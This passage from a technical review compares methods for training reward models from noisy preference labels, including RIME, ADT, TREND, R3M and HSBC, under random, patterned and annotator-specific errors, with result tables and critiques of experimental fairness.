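Here t counts training iterations. On the locomotion tasks c is 0.003, so the share reaches 30% after 100 iterations; on the robot-arm tasks c is 0.0003, so it takes 1,000. Like RIME, ADT starts leniently and becomes stricter, but its final cut-off is the 70th percentile of the losses rather than a fixed loss value.

Dropping a fixed share of the labels, as ADT does, has some advantages over a cut-off on the loss itself. Memorisation can loosen RIME's filter, but ADT keeps dropping 30% of the labels. It also can't leave the model with too little data, as the fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5 probably did on Walker.

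The drawback is that the share of labels dropped has to match the error rate. In Cheng and colleagues' test, both were 30%. If only 10% of the labels were wrong, dropping 30% would discard at least 22% of the correct ones, even if the wrong labels all had the highest losses. If 40% were wrong, at least 14% of the labels ADT kept would be wrong.

ADT also makes no allowance for unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose the preference buffer holds 900 old labels and 100 new ones about a movement the model has never scored. The new labels that contradict the model may well have the highest losses, and ADT could discard all of them because it drops 300 labels in total.

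### Letting reward models choose for one another

*TREND* also keeps a fixed share of the labels, but no reward model chooses its own training data. In each batch of comparisons, each of its three models selects the 60% of labels it fits best. The second model trains on the first's selection, the third on the second's, and the first on the third's. If the second model memorises a wrong label, it keeps training on that label only if the first model also fits it well.

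The protection is incomplete because the second model can still pass the memorised label on to the third. The models differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. If all three memorise the same wrong labels, exchanging selections won't help.

Keeping 60% of the labels matches an error rate of 0.4, the highest in the experiments. *TREND* recommends keeping a share close to the estimated share of correct labels, so the user needs a rough idea of the error rate. On Hammer at ε = 0.4, shares between 50% and 65% generally worked, with some loss of performance at the extremes. At ε = 0.2, keeping 60% would discard a quarter of the correct labels even if the models ranked every label perfectly.

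On Hammer at ε = 0.4, selection raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. Out of every 100 labels, it kept about 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. If one correct label is worth 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy ones, selection raises the value of 1,000 labels from 40 correct labels to about 216, even though only 600 labels remain. This estimate is somewhat generous, because the remaining errors are the ones that fit the models' predictions.

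*TREND*'s main results are hard to compare with RIME's because *TREND* uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. These demonstrations replace PEBBLE's novelty-driven pre-training and initially make up half of each batch used to train the policy, a share that falls to a quarter over 50,000 steps. They guide the policy directly and don't correct any labels.

On Button Press at ε = 0.4, PEBBLE failed completely. Adding peer selection raised the success rate to about 40%, and also adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without peer selection prevented total failure but didn't produce a good agent. When every method received the same demonstrations, *TREND* beat its baselines, which included RIME, by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on a drawer-opening task and 70 on Hammer. So the demonstrations matter a lot, but they don't explain all of *TREND*'s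 advantage.

Peer selection combines small-loss selection with an exchange of the selected labels between models. In a separate test on Hammer, each model trained on its own best-fitted labels. This did better than PEBBLE but worse than exchanging selections, so both parts seem to help, though the test covered only one task with five runs per method.

*TREND* also worked with real labelling errors, not just simulated ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, labelled comparisons for the drawer task and got 36.4% of them wrong. An existing method that trains on such labels without filtering succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while *TREND* succeeded about 90% of the time. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and *TREND* struggled too.

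### Weighting labels instead of excluding them

Under cross-entropy loss, a label with predicted probability q produces a gradient of size 1 − q on the gap between the two predicted reward totals. A filter sets this gradient to zero when q falls below the cut-off. A gentler method could multiply the gradient by the probability that the label is correct, which follows from Bayes' rule if the error rate ε is known. At ε = 0.3, a label with q = 0.12 has a 24% chance of being correct, so its gradient shrinks from 0.88 to 0.21.

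The assumed error rate, ε, then takes the place of the threshold. The weight is one half when q equals ε, so assuming a lower error rate gives a label more weight. If the user assumed ε = 0.1, the same label would get a weight of 0.55.

Some loss functions reduce the influence of unlikely labels without needing an error rate. If the model gives a clear-cut label probability q, the label's mean absolute error (MAE) is proportional to 1 − q, and the gradient with respect to the reward difference is proportional to q(1 − q). A wrong label with q = 0.12 therefore has as large a gradient as a correct one with q = 0.88. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label's gradient is about seven times as large as the correct one's.

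MAE also has a theoretical advantage when errors are random. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The average loss over correct and wrong labels is

(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p)

For any error rate below one half, the expected mean absolute error (MAE) is lowest for the same model that would minimise it if there were no errors. However, with MAE, labels to which the model gives a very low probability have almost no effect on training, even when they are correct. A model that is confidently wrong will therefore learn almost nothing from being corrected, much as if a filter had discarded the labels.

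The t-CE loss is a compromise between MAE and cross-entropy. It uses the first t terms of the series

−ln q = (1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …

Taylor cross-entropy keeps only the first t terms of the Taylor series for cross-entropy. With one term it equals mean absolute error (MAE), and with more terms it approaches cross-entropy, so t takes the place of the threshold. Cheng and colleagues used t = 4. If q is the probability the model gives to the label, the gradient with respect to the preference logit then has size (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)⁴). This is largest at q = 0.33 and shrinks toward zero as the label becomes less likely.

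Label smoothing, which here softens a label from 1 to 0.95, reduces every label's push from 1 − q to 0.95 − q, whether or not the label looks suspicious. A correct label with q = 0.88 then pushes with 0.07, and a wrong one with q = 0.12 pushes with 0.83. The wrong label pushes about 12 times as hard as the correct one, which is worse than under plain cross-entropy. Smoothing stops the model from becoming extremely confident, but this helps little if the model fits the wrong answer.

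This table gives the push of a label at four predicted probabilities:

| Method | q = 0.88 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.12 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| t-CE with t = 4 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Weighting by chance of being correct, ε = 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| MAE | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
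| RIME's final threshold on Walker | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted methods do much the same as RIME's filter, except that a small change in the reward model can't switch a label from full influence to none.

### Giving each label an offset

R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, explains a suspicious label by adding a correction to it. Let g be the predicted total of the chosen segment minus that of the other. Normally the label's probability is σ(g), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). R3M changes it to σ(g + δ), where δ is a separate offset for each label, and charges a penalty for using it:

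loss = −ln σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|

If the annotator chose the segment that the model rates lower, a positive offset can account for the choice without changing the predicted rewards. The penalty should keep most offsets at zero.

The penalty λ implies a threshold. For a positive offset, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to δ to zero gives σ(g + δ) = 1 − λ. The best offset therefore raises the label's probability to exactly 1 − λ, and a label that is already at least that likely needs no offset. This agrees with the formula that Bukharin and colleagues use:

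δ = max( ln(1/λ − 1) − g, 0 )

The term ln(1/λ − 1) is the gap at which a label's probability is 1 − λ, so R3M corrects a label when its KL divergence exceeds −ln(1 − λ). This threshold is 0.11 for λ = 0.1, 0.69 for λ = 0.5 and 2.30 for λ = 0.9. RIME's final threshold on Walker corresponds to λ = 0.62.

Unlike filtering, R3M limits the influence of a suspicious label without removing it. Beyond the threshold, where the offset is positive, the label's gradient with respect to the gap has a constant magnitude of λ, however unlikely the label is under the model. A confidently wrong model can therefore still learn from many correct labels that contradict it.

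With a small λ, almost every label pushes equally hard, so the model follows the majority. If many similar comparisons have an error rate of ε = 0.3, cross-entropy without offsets trains the model to give the correct answer a probability p of 0.7. With λ = 0.1, the correct labels' push of 0.7(1 − p) balances the wrong labels' push of 0.3 × 0.1 at p = 0.96. The gap between the two reward totals is then about 3.1 instead of 0.85, so the offsets undo much of the shrinkage that random errors cause.

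Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. This excludes a constant error rate such as 0.3. The proof also weights the penalty by 1/n in a loss that averages over n labels and sums the penalties, which is the same as λ = 1 in the formula above. At λ = 1, every offset is zero and R3M reduces to ordinary cross-entropy, so the theorem doesn't show that the offsets help.

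The experiments are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots, with ten runs per setting and three kinds of annotator error: answers sampled from the Bradley–Terry formula, short-sighted answers, and reversed answers on the pairs with the clearest differences. R3M beat plain cross-entropy in 26 of 27 settings. With moderately noisy Bradley–Terry answers, it raised the normalised return from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 0.41 to 0.65 on the one-legged Hopper. Both methods did badly when the annotator reversed a quarter of the labels, all on the clearest pairs. R3M's normalised return was then between 0.16 and 0.26.

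The tuning favoured R3M, however. Bukharin and colleagues chose settings by the agent's true return, and because they tried nine values of λ, R3M had nine times as many combinations to choose from. If the tuning used the same runs as the final results, the extra choices could have raised R3M's score. For example, if all the combinations were equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 0.25, the best of 81 ten-run averages would be about 0.07 higher than the best of nine. That could explain some of the smaller gains, but not the ones on Ant and Hopper.

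The chosen λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 with no clear pattern. With Bradley–Terry answers, noisier labels mostly led to a smaller λ, but with short-sighted answers, the mildest errors led to a smaller one. In a test on one kind of error, values close to the best λ also beat cross-entropy, so the setting needn't be exact, but someone without the true reward would still have to find roughly the right value.

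### Mixing comparisons

MCP, which Heo and colleagues published in 2025 as *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning*, adapts mixup instead of judging labels. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. If a comparison labelled (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.7 and one labelled (0, 1) gets 0.3, the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3). Standard mixup draws the weights at random, and the user chooses how even the mixtures tend to be.

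Mixing doesn't use the reward model to select labels, so the model's mistakes can't reinforce themselves through selection. It may also make wrong labels harder to memorise, because they keep appearing in new combinations. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that mixing spreads wrong labels into the new examples. At ε = 0.3, 51% of randomly mixed pairs contain at least one wrong label, although only 9% contain two. The total amount of error stays the same but is spread over more examples.

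### Eliminating reward functions

Xie and colleagues' own method, HSBC, filters reward functions instead of labels. It starts with all the reward functions a network can represent and collects comparisons in batches of ten. A reward function gets one vote for each label it agrees with, and the method eliminates functions with too few votes.

If a reward function needed all ten votes to survive, a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true one. HSBC therefore requires only a share 1 − γ of the votes, where γ is the largest share of wrong labels that the user expects in a batch. At γ = 0.3, a function survives with seven votes, so the true function is safe as long as no batch contains more than three wrong labels. The method doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong.

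Tolerance makes each batch less informative. A function that guesses at random gets all ten votes in about 0.1% of batches, but it gets at least seven in 17% of them. So it takes roughly four batches at γ = 0.3 to eliminate as many random guessers as one batch at γ = 0.

HSBC can't check every possible function, so it keeps 16 networks and trains them to satisfy a smooth version of the voting rule for every batch so far. It then replaces any that fail the exact rule with slightly altered copies of those that pass. The annotator labels only pairs on which at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest. The agent plans its movements in a simulator, using the networks' average predicted reward, rather than learning a policy.

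Xie and colleagues compared HSBC with a PEBBLE-style reward model on three control tasks, with five runs each. They set γ to the true error rate. These are the average scores:

| Task | Method | No errors | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | PEBBLE-style | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Cartpole | HSBC | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walker | PEBBLE-style | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
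| Walker | HSBC | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | PEBBLE-style | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| Humanoid standing up | HSBC | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

Planning with the true reward scores 473 on Walker, so at ε = 0.3 HSBC reaches 88% of the attainable score and the other method reaches 59%. On the humanoid, HSBC is ahead even when the feedback has no errors, so its lead there isn't all due to robustness.

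Xie and colleagues also varied γ on Walker with 20% of the labels wrong. Setting it to zero hurt performance considerably, while setting it to 0.3 made little difference. Overestimating the error rate therefore seems safer than underestimating it, although Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more labels.

Their guarantee holds only if the share of wrong labels stays at or below γ in every batch. If each label is wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others, 35% of batches of ten contain more than three wrong labels. At γ = 0.3, the true reward function would then have only about a 1% chance of surviving ten batches. The experiments seem to have avoided this problem because the simulated annotator reversed a fixed share of the labels in each batch. A real annotator won't spread mistakes so evenly, so a user would need larger batches or a γ well above the average error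 rate. Losing the exact true function may not matter much if similar ones survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Changing the reward model

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) drops the Bradley–Terry model and collects all the preferred behaviour segments in one set. A network turns the set into a single summary, and each step earns a reward based on its similarity to that summary. A wrong label adds one bad segment to a large set, so it should shift the summary only slightly, and its influence doesn't grow as the model becomes more accurate.

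This loses some information, because the better of two bad falls also counts as preferred behaviour. The method also relies on most labels being correct. At an error rate of 0.4, it and all its competitors performed worse, though it still beat them on several datasets.

Contradictory labels may also come from people with different standards. For such data, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models, called experts, and combines their predictions, weighted according to the behaviour shown. An extra training term prevents the system from relying on only one expert. Yuan and colleagues report better predictions and more reliable agents than with single reward models.

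The blend depends on the behaviour, not on who labelled it. If two people disagree about the same pair of segments, the model still makes the same prediction for both people, so their answers average out as before. The experts can help if people apply one standard to, say, slow movements and another to fast ones.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Cheng and colleagues tested several of the simpler methods on the same tasks as RIME, at an error rate of 0.3:

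| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| MAE | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| ADT | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing doesn't help, as expected from the table of pushes. MAE does nearly as well as ADT on Button Press but barely better than PEBBLE on Walker, where MAE's runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 295). MAE may gain little on Walker because its weak push slows learning and the task has only 1,000 labels and few training epochs.

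RIME has the best average on every task, but its lead over ADT is uncertain. If each average covers five runs, the lead is about 1.3 standard errors on Walker, about one on Hammer and less than half of one on the other two tasks.

RIME was also the only method with a warm start. Cheng and colleagues credit its moving threshold for the lead, but without the warm start RIME's two thresholds scored 457 on Walker and 64.7% on Button Press, below ADT's 572 and 74.1%. Neither difference is statistically clear, but these results give no reason to think RIME's thresholds are better than simply dropping the right share of labels. RIME's real advantage may be that users don't need to know that share, since it used the same thresholds at every error rate, while ADT's setting matched the true rate.

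Of the newer methods for robots, *TREND* comes closest to a fair comparison with RIME, because both used the same demonstrations and tasks. But *TREND*'s share suited the highest error rate, whereas RIME's settings came from tests at an error rate of 0.3. On robots, Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M only with plain cross-entropy. They tested it against a fixed cut-off on language models, where it did better on dialogue and about equally well on summarisation. Xie and colleagues tested HSBC only against the PEBBLE-style model. HSBC's Walker scores can't be compared with RIME's, because they use a different scale and come from planning instead of a learned policy.

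The most useful missing experiment is to run ADT with RIME's warm start on the same four tasks, setting the dropped share first to the true error rate and then deliberately too high and too low. This would take little compute. If ADT matched RIME even with the wrong share, there would be little reason to use ρ.

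## What happens when errors are not random?

Cheng and colleagues reversed labels at random, so each wrong label was surrounded by correct labels for similar behaviour. Real annotators tend to repeat a mistake whenever they see the same situation. A reward model can learn a repeated mistake as if it were part of the task, and the wrong labels then no longer look like outliers.

Suppose an annotator labels 100 comparisons with an error rate of 0.1, and ten of them pair a robot leaning forward with one standing still. If the errors are random, about one of those ten labels is wrong, and the model can learn the right answer from the other nine. If the annotator always misjudges leaning, all ten may be wrong. The overall error rate is still 0.1 if the other 90 labels are correct, but the model has no correct labels about leaning to learn from.

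Even if only 80% of the labels about leaning are wrong, the net push toward the correct answer on those comparisons is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the model learns the wrong answer. Once its predictions match the label frequencies, the KL divergence from those predictions is 0.22 for wrong labels and 1.61 for correct ones. At 0.972, the threshold RIME settled on for Walker, the filter keeps the wrong labels and discards the correct ones.

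Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, state the condition that fails here, which is that labels must be informative about the truth for every kind of input, not just on average. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the error rate must be below one half for every kind of comparison.

Errors in real data follow patterns. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, took one million clothing photographs with noisy labels, trained a network on half of them, and had it predict the noisy labels of the other half. If the errors had depended only on the type of garment, the network should have got at least 38% of those labels wrong. It got 16% wrong, so it must have learned to predict many of the errors.

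They also created patterned errors by changing the labels of the images that a network found hardest to classify. New networks fitted these errors more easily than random ones and reached a lower best accuracy on test images. The networks still learned general patterns first, but this effect, which small-loss selection depends on, was weaker.

Even a filter that removed every wrong label would leave a biased dataset. Chen and colleagues point out that if errors cluster near the boundary between two classes, the remaining correct labels may not cover that boundary. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) shows that small-loss selection becomes biased in this way, favouring regions with clean labels over noisy ones.

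### Four kinds of patterned error

Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depend on what the segments contain. Similarity errors fall on pairs of segments that are alike. The chance of a mistake is

min(1, 1 / ‖A − B‖²)

where ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the recorded states and actions of the two segments. At a distance of 1 or less the annotator is always wrong, and at a distance of 3 the chance is one in nine. In a variant, a neural network first compresses each segment to between 128 and 512 numbers, and the program measures the distance between the compressed versions.

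Magnitude errors occur in pairs that differ greatly in some physical quantity. For the locomotion tasks, that quantity is joint torque, because large torques can make a movement look unstable and hard to judge.

Margin errors fall on pairs for which the reward model predicts almost equal totals. The program reverses the label if

|R_A − R_B| < t

with t set so that a share ε of the labels is reversed. The KL test is no use on these pairs, because both answers have nearly the same KL divergence. Margin errors are also a moving target, since they depend on the current reward model. A person can't see the model's predictions, so this is more of a stress test than a description of human mistakes.

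Hybrid errors combine a behaviour score with a margin score:

score = α × behaviour score + (1 − α) × margin score

The program reverses the labels with the highest scores. α is 0.5 for the two similarity hybrids. For the magnitude hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several values and used what they call the optimum for each task and error rate. If that means the most damaging value, the results show more damage than this hybrid would typically cause.

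### How RIME coped

The main tests cover Walker, Cheetah (HalfCheetah in the paper) and Quadruped at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per setting. Walker and Cheetah had 1,000 labels and Quadruped had 4,000. These are some of RIME's average returns:

| Errors | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 309 | 313 |
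| Similarity | 517 | 381 | 270 | 214 |
| Similarity, compressed | 663 | 369 | 212 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 114 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 2 | 195 |
| Similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 0.04 | 156 |
| Compressed similarity and margin | 267 | 433 | 251 | 150 |
| Magnitude and margin | 338 | 403 | 79 | 130 |

The collapse on Cheetah at a 40% error rate is the clearest result. RIME still reached a return of 309 with random errors, but only 2 with margin errors and 0.04 with the hybrid of similarity and margin, which means the robot didn't learn to run at all. Across the three tasks and four error rates, one of the hybrids gave the lowest return in 10 of 12 cases.

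Li and colleagues stress the results at an error rate of 10%, where patterned errors led to a lower return than random ones in 83% of cases (20 of 24, counting a type of error aimed directly at the KL test). The share was 46% at an error rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The 83% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the 20 gaps reaches two standard errors. All the error types on a task also share one random-error baseline, so a lucky set of five baseline runs could tip eight comparisons at once.

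Their tests on robot-arm tasks provide better evidence for the same claim. Results were worse with patterned errors in all 15 comparisons at a 10% error rate. On Button Press, the five gaps range from about 2.6 to about seven standard errors. Patterned errors at a 10% rate can evidently do real damage despite the filter.

Walker is the main exception. Patterned errors did less harm than random ones in 21 of 32 Walker cases, including seven of the eight at a 20% error rate. At 30%, the return was 625 with magnitude errors and 663 with compressed-similarity errors, compared with 363 with random errors. Each gap is nearly three standard errors. A low random-error baseline may explain part of the difference, since Cheng and colleagues got 741 with random errors in this setting, which is higher than the return with any of the patterned types.

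Magnitude errors were also fairly harmless on the robot-arm tasks, where they depend on how far the gripper moves. On Button Press at a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 2,907 with magnitude errors and 1,238 with random ones. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect errors more easily when they all involve large torques than when they are scattered. That is possible, but a filter based on KL divergence does not directly detect such a shared feature. The wrong labels may instead have had little effect on what the reward model learned about pressing buttons.

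The harm done by similarity errors depends on the task. On Walker at a 40% error rate, they left a return of 360, three times as high as with random errors. On Hammer at 10%, they cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378. Two similar walking clips usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. Confusing similar clips of a robot arm can do more harm, because a hit and a near miss can look almost the same but only the hit completes the task.

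### When it was better not to filter

Li and colleagues ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF on the same tasks. None of these methods tries to detect wrong labels. Here are the results on Cheetah at an error rate of 40%:

| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
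| Similarity and margin | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

With random errors, RIME does slightly better than PEBBLE. With margin errors, and with the hybrid of similarity and margin errors, RIME learns nothing, while PEBBLE and RUNE both learn something. The filter is the most likely cause. Once the model has learned the wrong labels, RIME discards or even flips correct labels that contradict it, while PEBBLE keeps training on them. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of RIME's warm start.

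Li and colleagues write that RIME wasn't consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The average returns in their tables give lower figures of 81% (26 of 32 cases), 50% (16) and 28% (9). These cases include some with random errors. RIME also had three rivals, so if all four methods were equally good, it would fail to come first 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME did about as well as the others on Cheetah, better on Walker and much better on Quadruped.

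For someone deciding whether to filter, a direct comparison with PEBBLE is more useful. On patterned errors, PEBBLE had the higher average return in 18 of 28 cases on Cheetah, 8 of 28 on Walker and 4 of 28 on Quadruped. On the three robot-arm tasks, it was ahead in 9 of the 48 cases where both methods faced the same type of patterned error, and most of those nine were on Hammer.

RIME usually beat PEBBLE even when errors followed a pattern. The exception was Cheetah, where the two methods had tied in Cheng and colleagues' tests with random errors.

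Li and colleagues describe RUNE as the most stable of the four methods. On Cheetah it had the highest average in 16 of 32 cases, compared with nine for PEBBLE, six for RIME and one for SURF. RUNE's bonus for exploring uncertain behaviour may help by adding comparisons from outside the region where the annotator is unreliable, but nobody has tested this. SURF often did worst, as it had in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

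### Errors where the KL test is weakest

Li and colleagues also simulated errors designed to get past RIME. They reversed the labels on comparisons where the wrong answer would have a small KL divergence, meaning that the reward model already leaned towards that answer. Choosing these comparisons requires knowing the true reward, so no ordinary annotator would produce exactly this pattern.

In the worst case, non-random errors stop the model from improving. Suppose the model ranks 60% of comparisons correctly, the annotator's error rate is 40%, and the wrong labels fall on exactly the comparisons the model gets wrong. Every label then agrees with the model's ranking, so the filter flags nothing. At an error rate of 10%, the annotator would still correct 30 of the model's 40 mistakes in every 100 comparisons, but not the 10 in which the model is most confident.

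Returns were usually lower with non-random errors than with random ones. On Cheetah they were lower at all four error rates, falling from 309 to 26 at 40%. They were also lower on Quadruped at three of the four rates, and on the robot-arm tasks in all 12 cases. But on Walker they were higher at every rate, for example 822 against 633 at 20%.

One possible reason is that a label with a small KL divergence has only a weak effect on the model. If the model already ranks nearly every pair correctly, the wrong labels with the smallest divergence are on pairs with almost equal predicted totals, where a mistake may do little harm. Errors aimed at the KL test are then much the same as margin errors. Li and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.57 between the effects of the two types of error.

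### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models are an increasingly common source of labels, and their errors follow patterns too. Li and colleagues had three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL compare images from two tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Soccer, a Meta-World task, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. CartPole returns are negative, and values nearer zero are better.

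| Task and model size | Error rate | Return, model's labels | Return, random errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got 46% of the CartPole labels wrong, yet the agent learned the task. When the same share of labels was wrong at random, the agent failed completely. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² estimate, 1,000 labels with that rate of random errors are worth only about seven correct ones. Most of the model's mistakes, however, were on pairs of nearly identical images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right. A labeller that guessed on 92% of pairs and was right about the rest would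 also have an error rate of 46%, but the remaining 8% would still clearly show that the pole should be upright.

The two larger models made far fewer errors on CartPole, but the agent did worse than it did with random errors at the same rate. These results come from single runs, so they may mean little.

On Soccer, none of the models' labels led to a working policy. Some mistakes were again on similar images, but others were more serious. In one pair the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated the ball as out of view and preferred the other image, a label that penalises the agent for succeeding.

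*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that vision-language models were more accurate when two clips differed visibly and more often declined to answer when they didn't. The method therefore scores each pair by multiplying the predicted chance that the model will answer by the information an answer should provide. After removing near-duplicates, it sends the high-scoring pairs to the model. Success averaged about 88% across six robot-arm tasks, compared with 65% for the best earlier method that used labels from a vision-language model. The method also starts with a reward function written by the vision-language model, so better queries may explain only part of the gain.

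Wu and colleagues noticed another bias, in which the model favoured one clip because of its position, often the second. This should be much easier to filter, because a mismatch test fails only on patterns that the reward model can represent. The reward model scores each segment separately and has no input for its position, so it can't learn to prefer whichever came second. If the order is random, the resulting errors act like random noise when the reward model is trained.

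RIME's thresholds don't help when the labels are bad enough. *Preference VLM* applied them to labels from a vision-language model, without any human feedback, and found no significant improvement. The reward model learned from the wrong labels, and filtering by its predictions amplified the errors. The full method, which used 1,000 human labels for the uncertain cases, matched PEBBLE with 2,000.

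### Setting a threshold for uneven errors

People also err more on close calls. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that human labels became more accurate as the difference in true reward grew. On Walker, people agreed with the true reward on 67% of comparisons when the program chose queries by ensemble disagreement, as RIME does, and on 87% when it chose pairs that were easier to tell apart. The error rate that a threshold has to handle therefore depends on both the annotator and how the program chooses its queries.

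The error rate varies between comparisons, and the break-even point from Bayes' rule varies with it. The break-even KL divergence is 0.80 for near-identical segments with an error rate of 45%, and 3.00 for clearly different segments with an error rate of 5%. A single cut-off for the whole buffer will be too lenient on close pairs, too strict on clear ones, or both.

Being too lenient on close pairs often does little harm. Suppose that one annotator makes 40 mistakes in 100 comparisons, each on a pair whose true totals differ by 0.1, and another makes only ten, on pairs that differ by 5. The differences add up to 4 for the first annotator and 50 for the second, so the second may well do more harm despite having a lower error rate. Consistent with this, Bukharin and colleagues got poor results when errors fell on the clearest pairs.

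If the user knows which comparisons are likely to be wrong, a simple rule can beat RIME. For similarity errors on Walker, Li and colleagues trained only on the comparisons least likely to be wrong, keeping a share equal to one minus the true error rate, and consistently did better than RIME alone. Keeping the 50% least likely to be wrong, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. The test covers one task and assumes the user knows the type of error. Dropping all similar pairs could also hurt late in training, when an agent's attempts all look alike and the remaining improvements are small.

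Users usually have to find out whether the errors follow a pattern. They can adapt Chen and colleagues' clothing test to comparisons. If errors are random and occur at rate ε, a model can agree with at most a share 1 − ε of held-out noisy labels, apart from chance variation. If a small checked set suggests that 30% of labels are wrong, yet the reward model predicts 80% of the held-out noisy labels, the model has learned some of the annotator's mistakes. Choosing a threshold by agreement with noisy labels would then favor models that repeat those mistakes.

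Rechecking comparisons can also show where the errors are. Zhu and colleagues use a small set with both the original and the corrected labels to estimate error rates for different inputs, then adjust the threshold accordingly. Their guarantee doesn't cover regions where most labels are wrong, but a user can look for these. Suppose the user rechecks 100 comparisons, ten for each of ten kinds of behaviour. A kind with an 80% error rate would have at least six wrong labels about 97% of the time, while one with a 10% error rate would almost never have that many. Where most labels are wrong, changing the threshold won't help, and the user needs new labels for that behaviour.

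## Should trust be set for each annotator?

Errors can also depend on the annotator. One may be careful, another may click at random to finish sooner, and a third may misread the instructions and pick the worse segment every time. If the program records who gave each label, it can estimate how much to trust each person.

### What a consistently wrong annotator is worth

By the earlier estimate, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² correct labels. This value is zero only at ε = 0.5. It is 0.64 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.9, because the program can reverse the answers of an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time and get answers that are right 90% of the time.

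Suppose four annotators give 250 labels each, and three of them never make a mistake. This table shows how many correct labels the set is worth, depending on the fourth person:

| Fourth annotator | Use all labels as given | Discard the fourth person's labels | Reverse the fourth person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Answers at random | 560 | 750 | 560 |

Even a perfect filter would lose a quarter of the information by discarding the labels of the annotator who is always wrong.

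RIME reverses a label only when the reward model already assigns a probability close to 1 to the opposite answer. Reversing all of one annotator's labels also works on comparisons where the model does not yet favor either answer, and the model learns most from those comparisons.

### One signed number for each person

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduce TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), which learns a trust value α_k for each annotator k alongside the reward model. If ΔR is the predicted total of segment A minus that of segment B, the probability that annotator k prefers A is

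P_k(A ≻ B) = σ(α_k·ΔR)

With α_k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a probability of 0.88 for a gap of 2. With α_k = 0, the probability is always 0.5, so the label gives no information about the reward. With α_k = −1, the same gap of 2 gives 0.12, and a label for B from this annotator has the same effect on the reward model as a label for A from someone with α_k = 1.

There is no flip threshold to tune. The program starts reversing a person's labels when their trust value drops below zero.

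Training adjusts trust by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. For one label, the gradient with respect to α_k is

(σ(α_k·ΔR) − y)·ΔR

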